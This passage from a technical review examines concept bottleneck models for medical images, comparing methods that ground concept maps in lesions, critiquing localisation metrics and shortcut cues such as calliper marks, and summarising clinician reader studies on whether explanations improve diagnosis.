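| Active area includes the lesion point | 86.6% | 64.8% | 84.6% |
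| Overlap with the lesion box (Jaccard index) | 35.3% | 22.1% | 36.9% |
| Concept score remaining after blacking out the lesion | 80.9% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 47.7% | 51.7% | 50.2% |

The first two rows use Grad-CAM maps, so they measure something very close to what the loss optimized. On those measures, the new model performs about as well as the label-free CBM. The third row measures how the scores change when the lesion is removed from the image. The new model's scores depend much more on the lesion, even though the two models' maps are almost equally plausible.

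In the deletion test, Jeon and colleagues didn't black out an equal area of healthy skin for comparison, so part of the difference could be a general sensitivity to black boxes. About two thirds of the concept score also remained when the lesion was blacked out. Some of that may be the score's baseline, because a sigmoid gives 0.5 when there is no evidence either way, but some may come from the surrounding skin. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP is not designed to identify fine details, which is a serious limitation for findings as subtle as an indistinct margin.

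### Concept maps without outside guidance

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) learn concept maps from ordinary concept and class labels. They calculate each concept's map with a 1 × 1 convolution, as in SG-CBM, and add an entropy penalty that, as printed, encourages only a few concepts to be active at each location. They tested the model on bird images and on RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 everyday photographs and outlines for 18 attributes such as horns and tails, but not on medical images.

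Their main localisation results are mixed. On RIVAL-10, the Jaccard index between SL-CBM's concept maps and the true outlines was 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% of CSS, an earlier CBM built on CLIP. SL-CBM scored higher on compact IoU, 44.6% against 39.3%. Compact IoU divides the overlap by the area of the map alone, so a map can score well while missing most of the object. If an object covers 20 cells and a map highlights 5 of them and nothing else, the Jaccard index is 25% but compact IoU is 100%. SL-CBM's maps therefore seem tighter but less complete. Zhang and colleagues write that their model surpasses the others in localisation, but for the concept maps this is true only of compact IoU. SL-CBM also led on every measure for its maps of whole classes, though all the models scored below 0.5% on those.

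SL-CBM also computes its concept scores with an attention layer that combines the concept maps with a summary of the whole image, rather than just pooling each map. Information from anywhere in the image can therefore affect a concept's score through the summary, and the concept's map doesn't show that influence.

When Zhang and colleagues inserted true concept values on the bird dataset, SL-CBM's errors fell, while the two comparison models got worse. They attribute this to SL-CBM's better localisation. SL-CBM also predicted the concepts much more accurately to begin with (83.7%, against 69.4% and 59.2%), which might explain the result equally well.

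### A doctor reviews the examples

Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, have a doctor review what the model has learned, without needing outlines of the training images. Their model learns an atlas of prototypes for each concept, with 1,400 for the 14 concepts in TBX11K, a dataset of chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It compares each prototype with every cell of a new image, keeps the highest similarity and computes the diagnosis from those values. The model also highlights the region matching each prototype in a training image, so a doctor can inspect the prototype and discard it if it shows a shortcut.

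The doctor discarded 14 of the 1,400. Huy and colleagues then took the prototype that contributed most to a tuberculosis prediction and checked whether the peak of its map lay inside the annotated tuberculosis box.

| Model | Peak inside the box | Diagnostic F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, joint training | 55.1% | 88.6 |
| Prototypes before review | 60.9% | 94.4 |
| Prototypes after review | 79.5% | 94.0 |

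Removing 1% of the prototypes improved localisation by nearly 19 points. F1 fell by 0.4, which Huy and colleagues interpret as a hint that shortcuts had helped the original model, though so small a drop could also be chance. Unlike a penalty on the map, the review stops rejected prototypes from contributing to the diagnosis. However, the boxes mark the disease rather than the individual concepts, so the test can't show whether the model locates each concept correctly.

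A doctor can also guide the trained model by drawing boxes on a new image. The model multiplies its similarity maps by 1 inside a "look here" box, 0 inside an "ignore" box and 0.2 elsewhere. A similarity of 0.9 outside the boxes therefore becomes 0.18, which is lower than a similarity of 0.4 inside a "look here" box. When a medical student drew boxes for uncertain cases, F1 rose from 94.4 to 94.7. Rejecting wrong concepts instead raised it to 95.1, and doing both raised it to 94.9. These differences are tiny and come from a single student. An "ignore" box removes only the cells it covers, so the pixels under it can still affect neighbouring cells whose receptive fields include them.

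### Editing a concept to see what changes

GenCBM locates a concept by changing it. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, train an image generator (StyleGAN) on medical images, together with an encoder that converts an image into the generator's internal code. Linear layers predict the concepts from this code. The procedure for locating a concept has four steps:

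1. Move the code by increasing amounts in the direction that strengthens or weakens the concept.
2. Generate an image at each step and subtract the unedited reconstruction.
3. Smooth each difference and keep the 5% of pixels that changed most, leaving out very small changes.
4. Keep the pixels that appear in at least five of the resulting masks.

GenCBM predicted concepts with an average F1 of 63% on 3,611 skin images with seven concepts. This was the same as the dermatology system of Chanda and colleagues, which learns from experts' location labels. On CheXpert, GenCBM scored 39%, the same as a plain CBM.

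Fang and colleagues say their method gives the most accurate localisation of the models they compared, but they support this only with example images. They report no overlap score, although they could have computed one from the location annotations that came with the skin dataset. The maps look precise partly because the third step limits every mask to about 5% of the image, regardless of where those pixels are.

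Editing an image to strengthen a concept has an advantage over a heatmap, since a doctor can see in the edited image what the model associates with the concept. If a model had learned to recognise "visible lung edge" from chest drains, the edit might add a drain. The method is less informative when the edit looks right. If an edit sharpens the lung edge and raises the score, then the lung edge, or something that changes with it, can affect the score, but a drain might affect it too.

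### What each method leaves open

Of these methods, only blacking out the background limits which pixels of the original image can affect a concept score. The others constrain the map, the route from features to concepts, or the examples that the model compares with the image.

| Method | Location labels needed for training | What it constrains | What remains unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Expert marks on 30 of 1,136 images | Activation | The pixels behind each cell |
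| SG-CBM | An outline of every training lesion | Activation | The pixels behind each cell, and the position of a concept within its zone |
| Patrício and colleagues | None on the new images, if a trained segmentation network is available | Input and activation | The position of a concept within the lesion, and artefacts on it |
| Hou and colleagues | None | The features that define each concept | Whether the mask covers the concept or a shortcut |
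| Ramachandram | Keypoints on 27 or more images | Activation and architecture | The pixels behind each token, and leakage through exact scores |
| Jeon and colleagues | None, but relies on CLIP | Activation, through the influence map | Errors in CLIP's patch scores, and the pixels behind each cell |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Activation and architecture | The route through the whole-image summary |
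| Huy and colleagues | None, but a doctor reviews the prototypes | The examples that the diagnosis can use | The pixels behind each cell |
| Fang and colleagues | None | Architecture (concepts come from a generator's code), but not location | Which regions affect the code and the score |

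## Whether better localisation removes reliance on irrelevant regions

Most of the methods in the previous section try to move a concept's activation to the right place. What matters to a clinician is whether the concept score would stay the same if the irrelevant parts of the image changed. To get from the location of the activation to the evidence behind the score, three premises have to hold:

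1. On new images, most of a concept map's activation lies in the concept's zone.
2. Activation in a zone depends on the pixels in that zone.
3. Of all the things visible in the zone, the activation responds to the named concept.

For SG-CBM, Tonmoy and colleagues measured only where the activation lies. They acknowledge that separating spatial plausibility from clinical validity would need dedicated studies.

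### The energy metric repeats the training target

SG-CBM's energy metric is one minus its mass loss, so training that lowers the loss must raise the energy, whatever else changes in the network.

Energy is only an indirect measure of which pixels the score depends on, and training on it can make that measure unreliable. Most test scores resemble the training target, but this is not a problem when a model is trained and tested on diagnosing cancer, because the diagnosis is itself what people want to know.

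As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60% of plain CBMs that rely on the lesion have maps concentrated there, compared with 10% of those that rely on something else. Finding a concentrated map then multiplies the odds that a model relies on the lesion by 6. After training with the mass loss, the two figures might be 95% and 90%, and a concentrated map would multiply the odds by only 1.06. The peak and overlap measures have the same problem because they use the same maps and zones.

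### A label in the corner can set the score on the lesion

The grounding losses don't stop cells over the lesion from responding to pixels elsewhere. Suppose a large lesion's zone covers 50 of the 196 cells, and the network gives every cell outside the zone a value of −6. It gives every cell inside the zone 1.4 if the scan has a printed label in the corner and −1.4 if it doesn't.

| | Label in the corner | No label |
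|---|---|---|
| Pooled score | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Concept probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Separation loss | 0 | 0 |
| Energy in the zone | 99% | 96% |

The map lies almost entirely on the lesion in both cases, yet the concept score depends only on the corner.

This is an extreme case. Nearby pixels usually influence a cell most, so moving the activation onto the lesion probably moves some of the model's reliance there too, though the energy metric can't measure how much.

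### One zone for fourteen concepts

Shape, margin and echo pattern all share the lesion zone. Swapping the maps for "spiculated margin" and "heterogeneous" would therefore change neither map's energy nor the average over the lesion concepts. The same is true of any reshuffling of the 14 maps, so lesion energy contains no information about whether the model tells these concepts apart by location.

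Concept AUROC would fall after such a swap, but it doesn't depend on location. The example pictures can't settle the question either, because Tonmoy and colleagues averaged the maps of all the lesion concepts before showing them.

The same lesion mask could provide finer zones, with a ring along the border for the margin concepts and the remaining interior for the echo pattern. A 14 × 14 grid is too coarse for this, since a small lesion would have almost no cells inside the ring. A 56 × 56 grid, with cells 4 pixels wide, would have room for both zones.

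### Callipers on the lesion's edge

Even separate zones would not exclude a shortcut on the border itself, such as callipers, the small measurement crosses that sonographers place at a lesion's edges. *BUSClean* (Bunnell, Hung and colleagues, 2024) describes software that detects these marks. The paper warns that they can cause biases that are hard to notice, and notes that many papers using BUSI, a public breast ultrasound dataset, do not mention removing them.

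A calliper mark on the border is inside the lesion zone, so activation there satisfies the grounding losses. Blacking out the background doesn't remove the mark, and shrinking the mask enough to exclude it would also exclude the border, where the spicules are. A network may even respond to the arms of a small cross somewhat as it does to spicules.

Grounding could make this problem worse, because callipers show where the lesion is and a network could lower its grounding loss by learning to find them. If the loss also discouraged the use of background cues, callipers would be one of the few shortcuts left.

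Calliper marks only help to predict a diagnosis if they are more common with one diagnosis than another. *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks* describes an ovarian tumour dataset in which about 80% of both benign and malignant images had callipers. The model's sensitivity was 88.8% on images with callipers and 89.6% on images without them, and its specificity was 79.1% with callipers and 82.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test compared different images rather than the same images with the marks erased, but the result is what one would expect when callipers are about equally common in benign and malignant images.

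If callipers appeared on 90% of cancers and 45% of benign lesions, a mark would double the odds of cancer, raising a probability of 40% to 57%. In a CBM, the marks also need to be equally common whether or not each concept is present. If sonographers measured spiculated lesions more often than smooth ones, a network could learn to score spiculation from callipers, even if the marks were equally common on cancers and benign lesions.

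Eye photographs may contain a subtler shortcut of this kind. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, partly by comparing the disc with the paler cup at its centre, but disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a network on photographs that showed only the disc, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. When they enlarged the visible area only in the glaucoma images, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC to 1.0. They conclude that disc size affects the output. The enlargement also revealed a ring of tissue around the disc, which may have contributed. In either case, the network was not relying only on the comparison a doctor would make.

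### What the higher AUROCs add

Grounding also raised SG-CBM's concept and diagnostic AUROC. This gives some reason to think the model had switched to better evidence, since rearranging its maps alone would not obviously improve its predictions. However, the diagnostic gain is within the variation between runs, and any shortcut would still work on test images from the same collection.

If lesion energy tracked the quality of the evidence, we would expect it to rise with diagnostic AUROC. Across the six mask settings in the erosion experiment, their correlation is about −0.45, and the setting with the lowest energy has the highest AUROC. Six noisy results can't establish a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one. A better test would use images in which the irrelevant cues have changed.

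### Early tests on shifted X-rays

Researchers have run such tests on medical classifiers without a concept layer. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began with the assumption that a model which generalises well will have saliency maps that fall on the right anatomy. They trained networks with five methods that use masks:

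- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise the gradient of the output with respect to pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff compares the network's internal features for the original image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. It adds the penalty λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂, where o stands for those features.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two versions apart and trains the classifier to prevent it.
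- The "masked" method simply trains on the shuffled copies and tests on ordinary images.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the positive X-rays came from a Spanish dataset, PadChest, and 10% from an American one, while the test set reversed these proportions. The masks were circles that excluded the edges of the image. The other task was to detect pneumonia. Its confounder was the direction of the X-ray beam, and its masks were boxes around the diseased areas.

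The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the mask and the most important pixels according to integrated gradients.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
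| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Without the confounders, ordinary training reached 0.93 for the heart and 0.76 for pneumonia, so the shift greatly reduced performance. Some of the methods recovered part of the loss, but map overlap was a poor predictor of which ones did. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUROC and the lowest overlap, while GradMask had one of the highest overlaps but an AUROC no better than chance.

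Viviano and colleagues also tried the methods on simple drawings with a misleading mark in the corner. Better overlap went with better generalisation in the drawings, but they found no such relationship in the X-rays. They came to doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model has learned the wrong features.

If the circular masks covered half the image, a random map would have an overlap score of 0.33, the same as ordinary training. Integrated gradients may also have produced poor maps for networks that relied on the right pixels. The validation images had the same reversed confounder as the test images, so the researchers could choose settings that suited the shift, which a hospital preparing for an unknown shift could not do.

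ActDiff's result on pneumonia is still suggestive because its penalty is close to the definition of locality. ActDiff changes the background and penalises any resulting change in the features, regardless of what a map looks like. A CBM could similarly penalise changes in each concept score when the pixels outside that concept's zone change. This might reduce performance, since ActDiff reached only 0.63 for the heart and 0.60 for pneumonia when there was no confounder to remove.

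### Colour patches in skin photographs

Penalties can also target a known artefact. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 skin photographs from the ISIC collection. About half of the benign images showed a colourful patch, such as a plaster, but none of the malignant images did. A program found the patches by their colour, and the training loss penalised any contribution they made to the model's output.

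They calculated this contribution with contextual decomposition, which splits the output into a part due to the chosen pixels and a part due to everything else. The results are AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, with all patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Penalty on patches | 0.89 | 0.94 |

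The penalty improved results by only 0.02 on images without patches, and leaving out the patched images achieved half of that gain. RRR did much worse than ordinary training, but the comparison may be unfair because Rieger and colleagues had to train it with small batches due to memory limits and could not try many settings.

The table can't show how much the ordinary network relied on patches. Its AUROC was higher when the test included patched images, but the AUROC of the network trained without patches rose almost as much, probably because the patched lesions were easier to recognise as benign anyway. A melanoma with a patch beside it would be the most informative case, but the dataset contains none. Rieger and colleagues did find that heatmaps put less weight on the patches after the penalty, but Viviano and colleagues' results call this kind of evidence into question.

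Unlike a lesion mask, this approach works wherever the artefact lies. Software that detects callipers could supply their positions, and a penalty could then reduce their influence even when they lie on the lesion's border.

### Explanation penalties compared with removing the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, compared several penalties with simply deleting the background. Their method, ISNet, applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) during training and penalises relevance outside the mask. The loss is (1 − P) · L_class + P · L_heatmap, where P sets the balance between the two terms.

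One experiment used chest X-rays with a small shape added to the background, a different one for each of three classes: normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. The networks were then tested on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with the shape for a wrong class. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| Method | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
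| Ordinary classifier | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| Outlining the lungs as a side task | 0.667 | 0.341 | 0.156 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Penalty on gradients (RRR) | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Penalty on LRP maps (ISNet) | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Background removed before classification | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |

Only ISNet and background removal were unaffected by the shapes, as was also the case in two further experiments on photographs of dogs and faces. A network that learned to outline the lungs still used the shapes. A model can therefore find the right region, as SG-CBM's energy score shows it can, and still rely heavily on the background.

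The Grad-CAM result is the most relevant to SG-CBM because a Grad-CAM map and a concept map are both weighted sums of the backbone's deep features. A penalty on either one therefore applies to a coarse grid, not to the pixels behind it. The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty lost nearly half of its score when the shapes became misleading. Its score was already low, so poor training may partly explain the drop, but on the dog photographs the score fell from 0.935 to 0.100.

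ISNet's penalty extends back to the pixels, which probably explains why it worked better. It also outperformed background removal on the X-rays by 0.157, but the two were much closer on dogs (0.548 and 0.518) and faces (0.807 and 0.794).

A CBM could use the same penalty for each concept score. The original ISNet computes a separate heatmap for every output, so SG-CBM's 16 concepts would need 16 heatmaps per training image. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) reduces this to one or two by combining the outputs, and reports that the resulting networks outperformed several alternatives on COVID-19 X-rays from hospitals absent from the training data. But a combined heatmap can be used with only one mask, so the 14 lesion concepts could share a heatmap while shadowing and enhancement would need another. Neither version would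 remove a calliper shortcut, because both penalise only the use of the background.

Removing the background only during training is less reliable than also removing it during testing, as the software in Bassi and colleagues' experiment did. When Sourget and colleagues trained networks on X-rays that showed only the lungs and tested them on full X-rays from another dataset, the AUROC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.53. It was 0.67 when the training images kept a box around the lungs, and 0.72 when they were complete. The networks trained on masked images had not been given full X-rays before testing, which may account for much of the difference.

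### A background-swap test for a grounded CBM

The planted shapes give a clear result because they change the background while leaving the lungs alone. A similar test could show what SG-CBM's concept scores depend on, with a plain CBM trained on the same folds for comparison:

1. Keep a lesion and replace the tissue around it with tissue from another patient's scan. Measure how much each concept score changes.
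2. Keep the background and replace the lesion with healthy tissue. Measure how far the scores of the concepts that were present fall.
3. Do the same with the plain CBM, using identical altered images.

The pooled score before the sigmoid is the best quantity to compare, because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change even when the score does. The invented scores below for "spiculated margin" show how the test could distinguish two models with equally good maps.

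| Model | Energy in the zone | Original scan | New background | Lesion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 15% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Grounded CBM that relies on the lesion | 82% | 1.4 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Grounded CBM that relies on the background | 82% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If SG-CBM's results resembled the last row, its training would have improved only the maps.

The main difficulty, as in other masking tests, is that altered images can look unnatural. For this reason, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) does not treat such tests as a measure of faithfulness. In ultrasound, a visible seam around a pasted lesion could make an indistinct margin look sharp.

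Choosing the new backgrounds by diagnosis would help with this. Each lesion could appear once with tissue from a patient with cancer and once with tissue from a patient with a benign lump. Both versions have a seam, so its effect should largely cancel out when the two are compared. If the spiculation score is consistently higher with the cancer patient's background, the model must be using information in that background.

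Removing the lesion also needs a control. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) blacks out the region that seems to matter and, separately, a region of the same size on the opposite side of the image. Blacking out the first region lowered the probability of the model's original answer much more than blacking out the second, so the drop was not simply due to the presence of a black box. In breast ultrasound, the control region should be at the same depth as the lesion because tissue looks different at different depths.

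The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. For example, a jagged outline shows that the lesion was irregular. To avoid this, Sourget and colleagues removed a rectangular box in one version of their test. Networks trained and tested on X-rays without the boxed lung area still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's age, sex and X-ray view.

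They also showed a radiology resident X-rays with the lungs removed. The resident found 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. A similar check would be useful for breast ultrasound. If a radiologist could still judge a concept from the remaining tissue, some of that context would be legitimate evidence.

The part of the scan to keep depends on the concept. It has to include a rim of tissue around the lesion for the margin, and the tissue beneath and beside the lesion for shadowing and enhancement.

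BrEaST is large enough for a first attempt because the test compares each lesion with altered versions of itself, which removes much of the variation between lesions. But the dataset has too few normal scans to supply the healthy tissue, so most replacements would have to come from lesion-free parts of other scans or from a generative model.

Swapping the background would not reveal a calliper shortcut, because the marks would move with the lesion. Since BrEaST images have no callipers, researchers could add artificial ones to 90% of the cancers and 45% of the benign lesions, train SG-CBM and a plain CBM on them, and then reverse the proportions for testing. If SG-CBM's AUROC fell further than the plain CBM's, grounding would have increased its reliance on the marks.

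## Whether localised concept explanations help clinicians

A background-swap test could show what a concept score depends on, but a clinician sees only the explanation. Whether the explanation helps her depends on four separate outcomes: how accurate her diagnoses are, how confident she is in them, how much she says she trusts the model, and how well she can notice when the model is wrong.

AI advice often improves accuracy even without an explanation, so a study of whether explanations help has to compare explained advice with unexplained advice rather than with no AI.

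### Expert marks on 3,611 skin photographs

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a model that names signs of melanoma and marks where it found them. They started with 3,611 dermoscopic photographs of 1,981 biopsied melanomas and moles.

Fourteen dermatologists explained their diagnoses by choosing characteristics from a fixed list and outlining them on the photograph. The signs of melanoma on the list included thick branched lines, grey patterns, and black dots at the edge of the lesion. One dermatologist annotated every photograph and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. The training labels for each lesion included every characteristic that any of its annotators chose.

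The annotators knew the diagnosis, which prevented mistakes about the disease but may have affected what they saw. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may be more likely to see a grey pattern in it.

The model, a ResNet-50, scores the characteristics and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. It is therefore a CBM with a fixed rule in place of a trained label predictor. The training loss is

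L = L_C + 10 · L_A,

where L_C penalises errors in the characteristics and L_A is one minus the average Dice score between the model's Grad-CAM map for each characteristic and the experts' outline. As with Patrício and colleagues' coherence loss, the printed formula doesn't penalise activation for absent characteristics, though a small smoothing term, like the one in the formula Chanda and colleagues use for evaluation, would make it do so.

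The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained without annotations. Its Grad-CAM activation was 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network had learned false associations more often. This evidence is weak, like SG-CBM's energy score, because the training loss acted directly on the Grad-CAM maps.

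They also scrambled the pixels that each map marked as important and measured how much the output changed. This tests whether the marked pixels affect the output, but not whether other pixels do too.

### Three rounds with 116 clinicians

The reader study had three phases, at least two weeks apart, and 116 clinicians completed it. Nearly all were dermatologists, 82 board-certified and 33 in training. Each clinician diagnosed 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, with one shown twice to check consistency. In phase 1 they worked without the AI, and also chose and outlined the characteristics behind their diagnosis. In phase 2 they saw the same lesions with the AI's diagnosis. In phase 3 they also saw its explanation, with each characteristic named, a polygon around the most important region and the evidence described as strong or weaker.

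The polygons replaced the usual coloured heatmap because the dermatologists who advised on the design found that heatmaps hid the lesion.

| Outcome | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation | P for adding the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.52 | 7.78 | < 0.0001 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | – | 6.72 | 6.95 | < 0.0001 |
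| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |

(P is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The confidence and trust scores combine the published averages for cases where the model was certain and uncertain.)

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation improved accuracy for 52 clinicians, reduced it for 34 and left it unchanged for 30. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added.

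The average confidence and trust scores in the table each rose by about 3.5%, or a quarter of a point, but Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12.25% in confidence and 17.52% in trust. The published percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. That method exaggerates increases, because a change from 4 to 8 counts as +100% and a change from 8 to 4 as only −50%.

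Trust was also slightly higher when the clinician and the model gave similar reasons for the same diagnosis. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas but −0.1 for moles, which the model often explained with a vague label, "melanoma simulator", that many clinicians didn't accept. A model can learn to give the reasons clinicians expect without using the evidence they expect, so matching reasons alone don't justify trust.

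### Agreement with wrong advice

The last row of the table is this study's closest measure of whether clinicians noticed the model's errors. With explanations, they agreed with wrong advice 4.8 percentage points more often. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so explanations may have made no difference or done substantial harm, but they are unlikely to have helped much.

This could explain why agreement rose while accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on about 20% of the images, agreement with its errors accounts for 0.2 × 4.8, or about 1.0, of the 2.4-point rise in agreement. The other 1.4 points are agreement with correct advice. With only two possible diagnoses, each extra agreement with wrong advice cancels the gain from one with correct advice, so accuracy would rise by about 0.4 points, compared with the measured 0.9.

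The 63% and 67.9% include mistakes that some clinicians would have made without the AI, so they overstate how often it misled them. The phase 1 diagnoses could show which clinicians were right at first and then changed their diagnosis to match the AI's.

Describing the evidence as strong or weaker was meant to help clinicians decide when to ignore the model. Their trust was nearly the same whether the model was certain (6.95) or not (6.96).

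All of these comparisons are limited because every clinician saw the plain advice before the explained advice. By phase 3, most had already seen the lesions twice and had more practice with the task, which might by itself raise confidence. The explanation also combined names, locations and certainty, so the study can't show what the polygons contributed. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test the parts separately.

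### Eye tracking by the same group

A follow-up study did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 lesions, first with AI advice alone and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), equivalent to slightly less than half a lesion per dermatologist.

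Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% among the 51 participants whose eyes were tracked by webcam. Among the other 25, who wore a dedicated eye tracker, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, an increase that was not statistically significant in so small a group.

The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found an effect when the earlier one didn't. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. They saw only the model's most confident explanation, and the model was more accurate. However, the order was again fixed and no group saw plain advice twice, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular lesions, but they could still have improved by practising the task.

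The model also now predicts the diagnosis and the characteristics from two separate outputs, so it is no longer a CBM. Its explanation could include a grey pattern that had no effect on its diagnosis. The explanations were still associated with better accuracy, so any benefit did not depend on the named concepts determining the diagnosis.

The eye tracking recorded fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. Dermatologists made more fixations per case when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both with plain advice (19.6 against 14.2) and with explanations (22.7 against 16.7). This suggests they look harder at disputed cases. The higher counts with explanations are harder to interpret, because the screen then showed more to look at. When the AI was wrong, the counts with and without explanations did not differ significantly.

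Agreement with the AI rose again, from 644 of 753 cases to 658. Fixation counts can't show whether the extra agreement was justified.

### Ten clinicians and fetal ultrasound

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured all four outcomes in ultrasound. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation used heatmaps to show which parts of the image resembled parts of training images, but it did not name any concepts.

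To assess the ability to notice errors, they define "appropriate reliance" as following the model when its estimate is better than one's own and not following it when it is worse. Following a worse estimate is over-reliance, and ignoring a better one is under-reliance.

| Outcome | No AI | Model's estimate | Estimate with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
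| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The explanations significantly changed only one of these outcomes, confidence. Trust fell, if anything, and one participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

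With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also analysed average error and reliance with a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in every stage. A paired test, which compares each person's results across stages, would normally be more sensitive.

### Evidence for and against explanations

Reviews of explained AI in medicine also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Trust rose in four studies, fell in three and stayed the same in three. A fall in trust can be a good result, as in two of the studies, where trust fell because the explanation accompanied incorrect advice.

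Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 studies that measured effects on diagnostic decisions, 23 found a positive effect. The review accepts comparisons with no AI as well as with unexplained AI, so some of these effects may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. In one of the positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% with a saliency map added. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not significant.

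Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications. In the other, which tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer diagnosis, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and were harder to understand, but did not change trust. In the study with mixed results, explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this kind of danger the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong.

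The two studies that found a benefit used systems designed to prevent over-reliance, one of which showed clinicians contrasting explanations. An ordinary concept map has no such safeguard because it shows only the evidence for the model's answer.

The best evidence for localised explanations comes from chest X-rays. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with saliency maps than with unexplained AI advice. They were also better at telling the model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, which contradicts the claim that maps merely persuade clinicians.

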